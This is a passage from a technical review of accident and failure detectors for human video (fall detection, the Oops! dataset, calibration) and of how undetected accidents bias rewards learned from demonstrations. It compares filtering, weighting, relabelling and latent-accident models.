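Newer models do better on the narrower task of separating falls from everything else. Schneider and colleagues tested several of these models on Oops! footage, and the table applies the same arithmetic to three of them. All figures are percentages, and the last column assumes that accidents made up 10% of the clips before filtering.

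| Detector | Accidents flagged | Other clips flagged | Flags that are right if 1% are accidents | Flags that are right if 10% are accidents | Accidents among the clips kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, Kinetics | 76.7 | 37.8 | 2 | 18 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 84.6 | 19.2 | 4 | 33 | 2.1 |
| VideoMAE, trained on staged falls (Le2i) | 56.8 | 5.2 | 10 | 55 | 4.8 |
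| VideoMAE, trained on staged falls (UP-Fall) | 9.5 | 0.4 | 19 | 73 | 9.2 |

The detector in the last row has the most reliable flags, but it misses nine falls in ten, so it is almost useless for cleaning data. Qwen3-VL-8B removes the most accidents, but two-thirds of its flags would be wrong even if one clip in ten were a fall.

A detector's error rates also depend on the wording of its prompt. When Schneider and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B a longer instruction, it flagged 95.4% of falls, up from 85.2%, but it also wrongly flagged 43.6% of other clips, up from 24.1%. A designer who rewrites the prompt therefore has to measure the error rates again.

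A random sample of 1,000 ordinary clips would be enough to measure a detector's false alarm rate on new footage to within about 3 percentage points. Measuring the share of accidents it catches takes more work. An estimate within 10 points requires about 70 accidents, and if only 1% of clips show one, somebody has to look through about 7,000 clips to find them. Reviewing only the flagged clips would save time but would never turn up the accidents that the detector missed.

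### Shortcuts

A detector can score well on Oops! by using regularities in the dataset that have little to do with intent. The simplest is that failures tend to start near the middle of the video. Always guessing the middle comes within 1 second of a labelled onset in 53.1% of videos and within 0.25 seconds in 21.0%. *Memory-augmented Dense Predictive Coding for Video Representation Learning* (2020) describes the dataset as having one failure in the middle of each video.

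The fine-tuned Kinetics network scores 75.9% and 46.7% on the same two measures. A rule that ignores the video therefore gets 70% as many hits as the network at the looser tolerance and 45% as many at the stricter one, so the stricter score is better evidence that the network is using what is in the frames. A designer could also test this by trimming a few seconds from the start of each test video. A detector that had found the accident would still find it after the trim, even though the middle of the video would have moved relative to the accident.

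Another shortcut is to rely on intentional action coming before unintentional action, as the systems by Duka and colleagues and by Chakravarthy both do. This makes sense for fail videos but not for footage of a kitchen, where a whole morning may pass without anything going wrong.

A more basic problem is that the usual localization method picks the window with the highest transitional score, so it reports a failure in every video, even one of somebody making coffee without incident. The designer could require a minimum score before the detector reports anything, but choosing that minimum requires videos without failures, which Oops! mostly lacks.

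Xu and colleagues collected successful videos for their counterfactual method that are close to the right material, but they used them only for training. Running a detector on a fresh set of such videos would show how often it mistakes a successful skateboard jump for a failed one. It would also show how much the detector relies on the typical timing of failures in each activity, the shortcut that the counterfactual method aims to remove.

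It is harder to tell when a detector is using motion as a shortcut, because motion is also a legitimate cue. A detector can't do well on Oops! from the amount of motion alone, but one that relies heavily on sudden or chaotic movement will tend to flag a breakdancer and miss someone calmly locking themselves out. Changes in playback speed, such as a slow-motion replay or footage sped up for comedy, could also mislead it.

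### Which accidents are hardest to detect?

Epstein and colleagues compared their models' results across the 270 videos they had sorted by cause. The models did worst when the cause was in the environment, such as ice underfoot, or when something intervened suddenly, such as a swooping bird. They also had trouble when the person couldn't see properly or lacked relevant knowledge, for example that fire is hot.

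In most of these cases, the person's movements give little warning. Someone about to slip on ice walks much like someone on dry pavement, and a person who doesn't know a pan is hot reaches for it smoothly. To anticipate the accident, a detector would have to recognise the ice or the hot pan and predict how it could affect the person. For failures of visibility, it would also have to estimate what the person could see. Epstein and colleagues suggest that better gaze estimation would help.

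The models did better on scenes with several people, which the researchers suggest may be because interactions between people are easier to see. All these comparisons are rough, and the ranking could easily change with another sample. If 270 videos were split evenly among nine causes, each cause would have 30, and a score of 60% on 30 videos has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

Still, this pattern is a problem for reward learning. When a bird knocks a sandwich out of someone's hand, the person's behaviour up to that moment is excellent evidence of what they wanted, but the outcome is misleading. A designer would especially want to detect accidents like this.

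### When the frames don't settle it

Some errors would remain even if a detector extracted everything in the clip. Rahimi and colleagues note that actions do not always reveal the intentions behind them, and people sometimes hide them. *SPAN* (2025), which studies suspicious behaviour, compared video features with the names of suspicious actions. The similarities hardly varied, so the names did little to distinguish one kind of action from another. The researchers concluded that richer descriptions might help.

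A fall detector may lack the context it needs. Someone who has fallen and someone who lay down on purpose can look identical in a still frame, but Schneider and colleagues label them differently. On one set of staged falls, two video-language models labelled 95% to 97% of fallen people as lying down. The models received only two seconds of video at a time, which may not include the fall.

Part of that failure came from undefined labels. When Schneider and colleagues added definitions of the labels to a basic prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's score for recognising fallen people in real accident videos rose from 21.6 to 44.7 out of 100. Longer clips might help further by showing how the person reached the floor.

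In other cases, the missing evidence may come from long before the clip, or long after it. The table lists four.

| Case | Likely mistake | Context that could help |
|---|---|---|
| A planned stunt | Treating the fall as an accident | Rehearsals, earlier takes, a crash mat, the video's title |
| A prank | Giving the prankster and the victim the same label | Footage of the preparation, and a separate label for each person |
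| An error that nobody notices | Treating the action as a success | Later footage, such as the person returning to a locked door |
| A lucky accident | Learning that the method works | What the person said they would do, or whether they can do it again |

Some of this context is easy to get. Online videos usually have titles, and a home camera can keep the previous ten minutes of footage. But a detector can also use context as a shortcut. If it learns to treat crash mats as a sign of a stunt, it will be wrong about a gymnast who accidentally loses their grip.

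A newer test, *Perception Test 2025* (2026), has 269 questions about actions that people faked or got wrong on purpose. In one, a person covers several containers, and the model must identify which of five marked segments shows the person choosing a lid so small that it fell in. This requires close tracking of hands and objects, and guessing would be right only a fifth of the time. However, the question reveals the goal and the mishap, while a detector working through home video has to identify the mistake without any prior indication that someone chose the wrong lid.

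### Other footage and other people

The best test of transfer would be to train a detector on Oops!, leave it unchanged and run it on ordinary household video. The published tests on other datasets measure other things. Zatsarynna and colleagues applied their training method to LAD2000, a dataset of abnormal events, and reported better results than earlier methods. But abnormal events are not necessarily accidents. Xu and colleagues point out in their paper on probabilistic labels that many abnormal behaviours, such as stealing and fighting, are intentional.

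Xu and colleagues also retrained the counterfactual method on 200 videos from THUMOS14, a dataset for finding when ordinary actions start and end, and tested it there. It beat the other methods when predictions had to overlap closely with the labels, and came slightly behind the best one under a looser standard. The result suggests that the training method is useful for other problems. It doesn't show how often the detector would raise false alarms in a kitchen, because the method was retrained and the task did not involve failure. The later language-guided method by Xu and colleagues was built for transfer, so it is a natural candidate for a household test.

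The most direct evidence on how well detectors work outside their training data comes from studies of falls. Detectors trained on a single set of staged falls did much worse on real accidents, but more varied training recovered some of the loss. In Schneider and colleagues' tests on real accidents, a model trained on the largest staged dataset scored 52.3 out of 100. Training on eight staged datasets raised the score to 61.2, training on computer-generated videos alone raised it to 64.2, and combining the staged and generated videos raised it to 65.6.

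Adding real accidents to the training data had a larger effect, raising the score by 10 points to 76.0. The researchers used only a tenth of their 818 real videos for training, or about 80 clips. This is probably the most encouraging result on transfer for a designer, because a small set of labelled accidents from the intended setting may help more than thousands of staged ones. However, the test clips came from the same source as those 80, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that web videos contain too many spectacular falls and too few ordinary stumbles.

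There is much less evidence on whether detectors work equally well for different people. Schneider and colleagues trained a fall detector on generated videos of young and middle-aged adults, then tested it on generated videos of toddlers, children and elderly people. It missed noticeably more falls in the new age groups. A similar test across body weights found only slight effects. The researchers also prepared a split by ethnicity but reported comparisons only for age and weight.

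Generated video makes it possible to test detectors on age groups whose real falls would be unethical to collect, but it introduces its own biases. The video generator tended to make people smile as they fell, so the researchers asked for startled or panicked faces. A detector trained on these videos might learn to treat a frightened face as a sign of a fall, and miss falls where the person laughs.

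Epstein, Zatsarynna, Duka and their colleagues do not report error rates by disability or culture, and neither does the paper on counterfactual examples, but there are reasons to expect differences. Someone with a tremor or an unsteady gait may often move in ways that the detector has seen mainly in accidents. If it flags their ordinary movements, a designer who removes flagged clips will remove much of the evidence about what disabled people want. Similarly, in cultures where people usually eat, sit or sleep on the floor, lowering oneself to the ground is routine, but a detector that has rarely seen it may flag it.

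### Can the confidence scores be trusted?

Detectors usually output a score for each class, and a designer could use these scores to give doubtful clips less weight instead of deleting them. This works best if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the clips given an 80% chance of being accidents are accidents.

The same four papers report accuracy but not calibration. Duka and colleagues plot their system's confidence for six videos. It is high throughout the two videos the system handles best and lower near the onset in two harder ones. That is a good sign, but six chosen examples can't show how often the system is right when its confidence is 80%.

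Accidents are common in the training data, which is another reason to distrust the scores on ordinary video. Researchers often adjust the balance further so that the detector also learns rare classes. Zatsarynna and colleagues sampled all three classes equally, while Duka and colleagues gave each transitional clip nearly five times the weight of an unintentional one. Both adjustments are sensible for training, but they push the scores away from how often each class would occur in a home.

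Suppose a detector is trained on equal numbers of accident clips and ordinary clips, and its scores are calibrated for that mixture. A score of 80% then means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an accident. If only 1% of clips in new footage are accidents, the odds before seeing a clip are 1 to 99 instead of even, so the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. If 10% are accidents, the probability is about 31%.

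A designer who knows how common accidents are can make this correction without retraining the detector. But the correction depends on accidents and ordinary actions each looking the same in the new footage as they did in training. The results on staged and real falls suggest that they often don't. When they don't, the designer would have to recalibrate the scores on labelled clips from the new setting.

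## How does an accident get into a learned reward, and what can a detector do about it?

A spill that a detector misses can distort a learned reward in two ways. Some reward learners treat the end of a video as the goal, so they give a puddle a high score if the clip ends on one. Others infer how much people like an outcome from how often they produce it, so when someone often fails through clumsiness, these learners infer only a weak preference for the outcome the person was trying to produce.

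### When the end of the clip becomes the goal

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a system trained on unlabelled first-person video of everyday activities. VIP needs no labels because it picks a random stretch of video and treats its last frame as the goal the person was trying to reach. That frame earns a reward of 0 and every other frame earns −1, so a frame's total future reward depends on how many steps remain before the end.

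An encoder, φ, turns each frame into a list of numbers, and training arranges them so that the distance between two frames reflects the time between them. To use VIP, a designer supplies a picture of the desired result, g. A robot that moves from frame oₜ to frame oₜ₊₁ then earns

reward = ‖φ(oₜ) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(oₜ₊₁) − φ(g)‖

which is positive if the move brought it closer to the picture.

Ma and colleagues justify this by saying that human videos "naturally contain goal-directed behavior". If a stretch of the coffee clip ends at 6 seconds, the puddle becomes the goal. The puddle then scores highest, the full mug slightly lower, and the pouring lowest.

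Other stretches of the same clip end on the full mug, and a designer who supplies a picture of a full mug as the goal isn't asking for a puddle. The accident still distorts the reward, but more subtly. The puddle appears within a second of the full mug, so training tends to place the two close together, and the learned distance from the full mug to the puddle is the same as the distance back. A robot that filled the mug and then knocked it over might therefore lose very little reward.

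Progress estimates trained on elapsed time are more exposed to accidents, because they don't need a goal picture. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, points out that labels based on elapsed time can't show when an achievement is later lost. *UR-VC* (2026) describes a label that kept rising when a robot's grip on a cloth slipped and the wrinkles came back. After the method corrected the labels to reflect how the cloth looked, progress fell over about the next 1.7 seconds in 13.4% of frames.

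A related technique, *hindsight relabelling*, treats an attempt that missed its goal as a successful attempt at whatever it reached instead. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that one popular version introduces no bias if each action always has the same result, but overrates actions whose results depend on chance. In the paper's counterexample, one action sends the learner to a random place and freezes it there. Relabelling counts any landing place as a success, so the learner learns to choose that action every time. VIP's derivation also assumes that chance plays no part, but accidents are chance results.

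### When accident rates look like preferences

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many kinds of reward learning fit a single formula:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here c is what the person chose, the sum covers every option c′ they could have chosen, and r is the reward. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, they choose at random, and when it is very high, they almost always choose the best option. When the person demonstrates a task, the formula treats everything that happens, including any accident, as their choice.

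Suppose a learner has many clips of people pouring coffee, distinguishes only clean pours from spills, and finds that 10% are spills. Dividing the formula for a clean pour by the formula for a spill cancels the sum:

0.9 / 0.1 = exp(β × [r(clean) − r(spilled)])

r(clean) − r(spilled) = ln 9 / β ≈ 2.2 / β

This calculation doesn't include how much the person minds spills, so someone pouring next to a laptop and someone pouring over a sink get the same result if they spill equally often. The comparison with other preferences is also wrong, so not knowing β doesn't excuse the error. If people take milk in 90% of the clips, the learned reward would give taking milk exactly the same weight as not spilling.

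Filtering raises the gap. The fine-tuned Kinetics network would cut the share of spills from 10% to about 4%, for a gap of ln 24 / β, or about 3.2/β. Qwen3-VL-8B would leave about 2%, for a gap of just over 3.8/β. A perfect detector would leave no spills, so the gap would have no upper limit. The inferred dislike of spills now depends on the detector's error rates as well as on how often people spill, but still not on how they feel about spilling.

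A learner can avoid the problem if it is given the probability that each action will go wrong. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) accounts for the probability of each action's outcome. If reaching past a mug tips it over 10% of the time, the method can attribute all the spills to chance and infer preferences from what people chose to do, such as moving the mug out of the way first. But it needs those probabilities in advance. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on taxi routes, where they had a map and could treat the result of every turn as certain. Nobody has comparable data on how often people knock over mugs when they reach past them.

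### Dropping, cutting and weighting

The simplest way to use a detector is to drop every clip it flags. This assumes the remaining clips are a fair sample of what people want, which is wrong if the detector tends to flag particular people or activities. Dropping whole clips also discards the lead-up to each accident, when the person is usually still pursuing their goal.

*Cutting* the clip where the accident starts keeps the lead-up. Idrees and Choi did this with their simulated humanoid. They define a "point of no return" as the last moment when the person's movement is still useful for the task. GPT-5 estimated a range of times for this point, and in each training run the robot stopped copying the person at a random moment within that range. This should make the method less sensitive to small timing errors than a single cut.

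Cutting a clip creates a new problem for learners that treat the last frame as the goal. If the coffee clip is cut at 5.1 seconds, the goal becomes an arm in mid-swing beside a full mug. If the cut comes half a second late, the tipping mug gets the highest score. A skateboarding clip cut at the start of a fall may end in mid-air, and a progress estimate based on elapsed time would learn that a skater in mid-air has completed the trick. The designer therefore has to mark cut clips as unfinished.

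Cutting out the accident and keeping the recovery is also risky. *ProgressFlip* (2026) measures progress in robot runs by comparing frames a fixed interval apart. When a person takes over from a failing robot during that interval, the robot gets credit for the person's repair. Similarly, an interval that runs from the spill to the wiped counter would give the spill credit for the cleaning.

*Weighting* keeps every clip but lets doubtful ones count for less. The learner looks for the reward that maximises

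Σᵢ wᵢ × log P(clipᵢ | r)

where wᵢ is the probability that clip i shows an intended outcome. This assumes that the detector's scores are calibrated. It also inherits the arithmetic of filtering. If spills get an average weight of 0.3 and clean pours 0.8, spills make up 4% of the weighted total, and the inferred gap is again 3.2/β.

The weights can also be estimated along with the reward, without a detector. Zheng, Liu and Ni, in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, give each action its own unknown reliability, which works much like a separate β. Their program alternates between estimating the reward and estimating which actions fit it too badly to count. They had taxi drivers in mind, most of whom take sensible routes while a few are inexperienced or take detours to raise the fare. The method assumes that most behaviour is reliable, so it would work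 poorly for an accident that happens often. It could also treat a sincere but unusual preference as an error.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a similar reweighting for people's stated preferences, because a single fixed β can't represent errors that follow a pattern.

### Negative examples and inferred goals

A designer can also use the footage after the onset as a *negative example*, training the reward to score it below what came before. This assumes that the person minded the outcome, not just that they didn't intend it. False alarms therefore do more harm. If a detector flags a child smashing a piñata, dropping the clip loses one example of something the child enjoys, but using it as a negative example teaches the learner that the child dislikes it.

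Treating the whole clip as negative also penalises the pouring. A finer approach is to compare moments within the clip, as *Event2Reward* (2026) does with successful and failed robot runs. For the coffee clip, a designer could rank both the full mug and the wiped counter above the puddle, so that the wiping would not get the same low score as the spill.

Real failures are scarce in robot data, so some researchers make artificial ones by playing successful videos backwards. But Liang and colleagues point out that a real setback, such as dropping an object, unfolds forwards in time. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang and colleagues use real mistakes instead. During a mistake, their progress label falls as fast as it had been rising, but never below zero. Afterwards it climbs again towards the end of the step. If progress had reached 0.6 and was rising by 0.05 per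 second, a two-second mistake would lower it to 0.5. The drop depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much damage it does, so smashing a mug could lower the label as much as spilling a few drops.

Another option is to *relabel* the clip with the goal that a model infers from the failed attempt, so that the spill becomes evidence that somebody wanted coffee. Idrees and Choi combine this with cutting. Relabelling assumes that the inferred goal is correct, and models are most likely to get unusual goals wrong. If a model always guesses an ordinary goal, it will add thousands of examples of ordinary goals to the training data. The reward learner would then learn mostly from the model's assumptions about people and little from the videos.

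### Treating the accident as a hidden cause

A designer can instead build accidents into the learner's model of behaviour, as a hidden variable that is either on or off in each clip:

P(o | r) = (1 − a) × exp(β × r(o)) / Σ exp(β × r(o′)) + a × q(o)

Here o is the outcome, a is the probability that an accident determined it, and q(o) is the probability of that outcome when an accident happens. The first part covers outcomes people chose, and the second covers outcomes determined by accidents.

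Learning from human judgements offers a precedent for this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose the better of two short clips of a program's behaviour. They assumed a 10% chance that the answer was random, because they expected people to make some errors however easy the choice. Under the ordinary formula, errors almost disappear when one option is much better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) estimates the chance of a random answer from the data, and *B-Pref* (2021) builds a fixed chance of a wrong answer into simulated judges.

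Accidents are harder to handle because nobody knows how often they happen. Suppose again that 10% of pours end in a spill, and that every accident causes one. The table shows what the learner would infer under different assumptions about a.

| Assumed accident rate (a) | Share of the other clips that are spills | Inferred gap between clean and spilled |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.2/β |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.9/β |
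| 8% | 2.2% | 3.8/β |
| 9% | 1.1% | 4.5/β |
| 10% | 0% | No upper limit |

Every row fits the clips equally well. A clumsy person who hates spills and a steady-handed one who hardly minds them can spill equally often, so a learner can't work out both a and the reward from the number of spills alone.

A detector could supply the missing information by estimating *a* separately for each clip. But if the detector's input includes the puddle, its score already reflects that evidence of an accident, so using the score as *a* in the formula would count the puddle twice. A cleaner method would estimate *a* only from evidence other than the outcome, such as the arm's movement and where the person was looking.

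With the right value of a, the learner no longer mistakes clumsiness for indifference, but it still has no measure of how much the person minds the accident.

### What people do next

The person's reaction can help to provide that measure. Jeon and colleagues argue that people reveal preferences through behaviour that they don't mean as instruction. In one of their examples, someone who switches off a robot in a panic shows that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward. Reaching for a cloth can be interpreted in much the same way. After the spill, the person can wipe the counter or leave it, and both options are deliberate. If they wipe it 95% of the time, the formula gives

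r(wiped) − r(puddle) = cost of wiping + ln 19 / β ≈ cost of wiping + 2.9/β

This result doesn't depend on how often the person spills. The dislike also increases with effort, so someone who scrubs at a stain for twenty minutes is taken to mind the spill more than someone who dabs at it once.

The calculation covers only the puddle, not the wasted coffee or a scalded hand, and it assumes that the person was free to leave the puddle. A café employee may wipe the counter only because the job requires it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can misjudge which options a person had, and may then infer the wrong reward.

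Many short clips also end before the person reacts to an accident such as a spill. When a clip does include the reaction, a detector trained on the Oops! dataset will tend to label it unintentional along with the spill. Cutting or down-weighting the footage labeled unintentional would then remove or weaken the best evidence that the spill was unwanted.

Jeon and colleagues also treat the state of a room as evidence of what people want, since shoes lined up by the door suggest that somebody wanted them that way. Accidents can get back into the learned reward this way, because a stain that nobody managed to remove would look like something the household chose.

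### Objections to filtering

An unintended outcome isn't always unwanted. A cook whose hand slips may add more chilli than intended, enjoy the result and use the same amount next time. Dropping the first clip does little harm, because the later clips show the preference. Using it as a negative example would teach the learner to avoid an amount the cook came to like. A designer should therefore label a clip negative only when something besides the detector's score, usually the person's reaction, suggests that the person minded.

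Filtering also removes evidence about danger and recovery. A learner that has never seen a spill has no basis for scoring one, so a household robot that spills coffee may get no useful reward for cleaning it up. Wang and colleagues similarly object that training only on successes and reversed videos underuses real failures and recoveries. The designer can keep the footage for learning what happens when an elbow hits a mug and how people recover, and exclude only the accident itself from the evidence about goals. To do this, a detector must find the end of the accident as well as its start, but Oops! labels don't mark the end.

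Errors that vary with skill or difficulty are harder to deal with. If beginners spill 20% of the time and experts 2%, the basic formula gives reward gaps of 1.4/β and 3.9/β, as if experts disliked spills almost three times as much as beginners do. Giving beginners a lower β would help with spills but distort their other preferences, since a clumsy person can choose milk as reliably as anyone else. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting β to the person is useful but can't always account for systematic biases.

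*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models people whose estimate of the reward improves with experience. That model fits a beginner who doesn't yet know what good coffee tastes like, but not one who knows what a clean pour looks like and still spills.

Dropping failures can make this bias worse. Suppose 100 people make a soufflé and 100 make toast, and 60 soufflés collapse and 5 slices burn. A perfect filter leaves 40 soufflés and 95 slices of toast, so the learner infers a preference for toast of about 0.9/β, even though the same number of people wanted each. Counting each surviving soufflé 2.5 times and each surviving slice about 1.05 times would correct this, but the designer would need to know the failure rate for each task.

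Rare, random accidents mostly average out in a large enough dataset. If one pour in 1,000 ends in a spill, the inferred reward gap between a clean pour and a spill is 6.9/β, enough to outweigh most other preferences. Common accidents don't average out, because more data doesn't change their share. If 10% of pours end in a spill, the inferred gap is 2.2/β whether there are a thousand clips or a million, and the extra clips only reduce the uncertainty around that wrong estimate. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if a model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from their behaviour.

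Averaging may not improve progress estimates based on elapsed time, even when accidents are rare. For example, puddles appear only in clips with spills, often near the end, so clips without spills don't lower the puddles' score.

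## Do rewards improve when failures are labelled?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve detecting accidents in human video, filtering or relabelling them, learning a reward from the result, and comparing it with a reward learned from all the footage. Epstein and Vondrick trained a network on human accidents, but it learned to describe goals rather than score outcomes. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes mostly from robots. In most of the experiments, somebody told the learner which attempts had failed.

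### Staged human failures

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, came closest to testing this. They filmed a person doing five tabletop tasks by hand, such as stacking cups and pouring the contents of a cup into a box. Each task had one success and 19 deliberate failures, and an annotator scored every attempt from 0 to 1, allowing partial credit. They fine-tuned Robometer, a reward model that estimates a robot's progress from video, on these recordings. They fine-tuned other copies on robot failures, which came from an operator guiding the arm by hand, a control program's own attempts and a simulator. A robot then practised three of the tasks with each reward and did 20 test trials per task.

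The robot succeeded in 40% of trials with the original Robometer and in 60% to 73% with the fine-tuned copies. Guiding the arm by hand produced the most useful failures, but human video was nearly as useful and much cheaper to collect.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the failures. The fine-tuned copies had also learned from successful robot demonstrations of the same tasks, and the researchers did not test a copy fine-tuned on those successes alone. The original model was also unusually bad at scoring cup stacking. It gave the scene about half the full score before any cup had moved, because some cups were already stacked, and practising with those scores cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. Correcting the scores for that task alone could account for a good part of the average improvement.

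The human failures were real video with human labels, but the person failed on purpose. The partial credit applied only to the last frame of a failed attempt, so the labels didn't show when it went wrong. An accident detector could add that information. It might not need many examples, since going from 5 to 20 human attempts per task barely changed how well Robometer ranked robot runs. Fine-tuning on 20 of the control program's attempts per task made the rankings worse than no fine-tuning, although larger sets also meant longer training.

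### Early methods for known failures

Grollman and Billard (2011) used demonstrations by people who tried a task and failed. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, explain that somebody had to label these demonstrations as failures and sort them by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. This sorting provides much of the answer, because if some throws land beyond a basket and others land in front of it, the right throw is somewhere in between, much as Meltzoff's misses surrounded the button. The method suits poor aim better than accidents, since a mug knocked over by an elbow doesn't overshoot or undershoot anything.

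Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) extended maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the approach by Ziebart and colleagues, to use failures alongside successes. Their method describes behaviour by a list of features, such as whether there is coffee on the counter. Let μₖ be the average value of feature k. The learner looks for a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a set of weights wₖ that maximise

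H(π) + Σₖ wₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σₖ wₖ²

subject to

μₖ(π) = μₖ(successes) and zₖ = μₖ(π) − μₖ(failures)

H(π) measures how varied the policy's choices are, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. The first condition makes the policy resemble the successes. The term Σₖ wₖzₖ favours policies whose features are far from those of the failures (*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018).

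For a given gap zₖ, the best weight is zₖ/λ. Suppose coffee ends up on the counter in 90% of the failures and none of the successes, while the person picks up the pot in every failure and success. A policy that matches the successes has a gap of −0.9 for spilled coffee and 0 for picking up the pot, so the failures add a penalty of 0.9/λ for spilled coffee and nothing for picking up the pot. The method doesn't penalise the pouring just because it came before a spill. But it would also penalise a harmless difference between the failures and successes. If most of the spills happened in a kitchen with blue tiles and the tiles were one of the features, the learned reward would penalise blue tiles.

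Brown and colleagues note that the method needs labelled demonstrations and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version that uses a neural network for the reward but still takes successes and failures as separate inputs, along with a table of how each action changes the situation. Household video has neither the labels nor the table.

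### Detecting success in human video

A success detector could do the labelling, but in an early test on everyday human video, one performed poorly on new videos. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, fine-tuned Flamingo, a video-language model, on clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. The model had to judge whether the person had completed a stated action. Averaged over successes and failures, its accuracy was 99% on the training clips but 62% on clips from new videos, where guessing would score 50%. Without fine-tuning it scored 50%, or 52% with four examples in the prompt.

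Flamingo is now an old model, and newer ones would probably do better. The clips were real human video with labels, but the negative examples counted as failures came from before the action had taken effect, and they often showed its beginning. This is a larger problem than the model's age, because a detector can learn from such examples to recognise unfinished actions without learning to recognise ones that went wrong.

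### Filtering by the order of progress

Generative value learning (GVL), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no labelled failures. It shows a video-language model the frames of a clip in shuffled order and asks how complete the task is in each one. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, the shuffling counters the assumption that progress rises with time. The method then puts the estimates back in order and calculates their rank correlation with time, called *value-order correlation*. The correlation is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before it. A designer can drop clips with low correlations, assuming that competent attempts make steady progress.

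Suppose the estimates for eight frames of the coffee clip are 5, 15, 30, 50, 70, 90, 40 and 45, dropping after the spill. Their correlation with frame order is 0.64. A successful clip could score just as low if the person filled the mug early and then spent the rest of the clip rinsing the pot. If the model doesn't detect the spill and its estimates keep rising, the coffee clip gets a perfect score.

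This kind of filter has worked on robot recordings. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used their model to pick the 100 segments of unlabelled footage that best matched an instruction, either by comparing pairs or by value-order correlation. They trained a robot to imitate those segments. On two tasks, its success rate averaged 4.5 times that of a robot trained on segments picked by the best alternative filter. The alternative filters also often picked segments of the right task, but more of those segments showed failed or clumsy attempts.

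That is a rare example where failures that were detected rather than labelled affected what a system learned. The failures were real, but a robot made them, and the system learned to copy actions instead of learning a reward.

Researchers already filter human video for robot learning, though apparently not for accidents. *Ego Guidance* (2026) describes selecting Ego4D clips for motion quality and visible hands, and reports that these were more useful than unfiltered video. A clip of an accident, such as someone knocking over a mug with both hands in view, could pass both checks.

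### Failures made from successes

Reversing part of a successful robot video is an easy way to make an artificial failure. In *ReWiND* (2025), the video plays forwards to a chosen moment and then backwards. If it reverses just as the robot grasps a cup, it looks as though the robot tried to pick up the cup and dropped it. The labels can be generated automatically, because progress should fall while the video plays backwards.

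Some rewound videos are physically impossible, such as one in which coffee flows up into the pot. ReWiND argues that this is harmless because a robot will never produce such a video. But rewinding a video of a clean pour can't imitate a real spill.

*RoboReward* (2026) instead pairs successful robot videos with instructions that they don't fulfil, and cuts videos short so that they show only partial progress. The two resulting models came first and fourth of 22 on the project's own test, ahead of much larger general models. Training a real robot also worked better with the larger RoboReward model than with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

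However, a video that stops early never shows progress being lost. Liang and colleagues compared 27 reward models for their survey and found that RoboReward was good at filtering finished runs but the worst at detecting regressions (losses of progress, such as spilling a full mug of coffee).

### What do real failures add?

Robometer provides the clearest comparison. Its basic training uses successful videos, with progress labels based on elapsed time. A second objective trains the model to prefer whichever of two videos shows the task done better. These pairs can include a failed attempt even if nobody has marked when it went wrong.

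Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained one version on progress alone, a second with pairs made only from successful videos (including rewound ones), and a third with failed attempts as well. They did this once in simulation, with 1,709 successes and 1,929 failures, and once with their full collection of about a million videos. The table shows how well each version ranked attempts at tasks in new test sets (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance) and how much higher it scored successes than failures.

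| Training | Ranking, simulation | Gap, simulation | Ranking, new real scenes | Gap, new real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With pairs, no failures | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With pairs, including failures | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Failed attempts improved the rankings in both settings, but in the real scenes, the pairs made from successes helped more. In simulation, adding failures more than doubled the training set, so some of the gain there could have come from having more video.

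On successful videos, the progress-only version had a value-order correlation above 0.9, and adding labelled failures barely raised it. Testing a reward only on successes would therefore miss most of the benefit of labelling failures.

Policies also learned faster with the failure-informed reward than with the other versions, on two simulated tasks with five runs each. This supports giving a reward learner examples of failure, which is different from removing failures. Robometer needs failed attempts to be labelled, so an unlabelled accident in its human video could still count as progress.

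Knowing when a failure happened may improve rewards further. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models' rankings of real robot runs with people's rankings. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot pours nuts and some land outside the plate, yet the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising.

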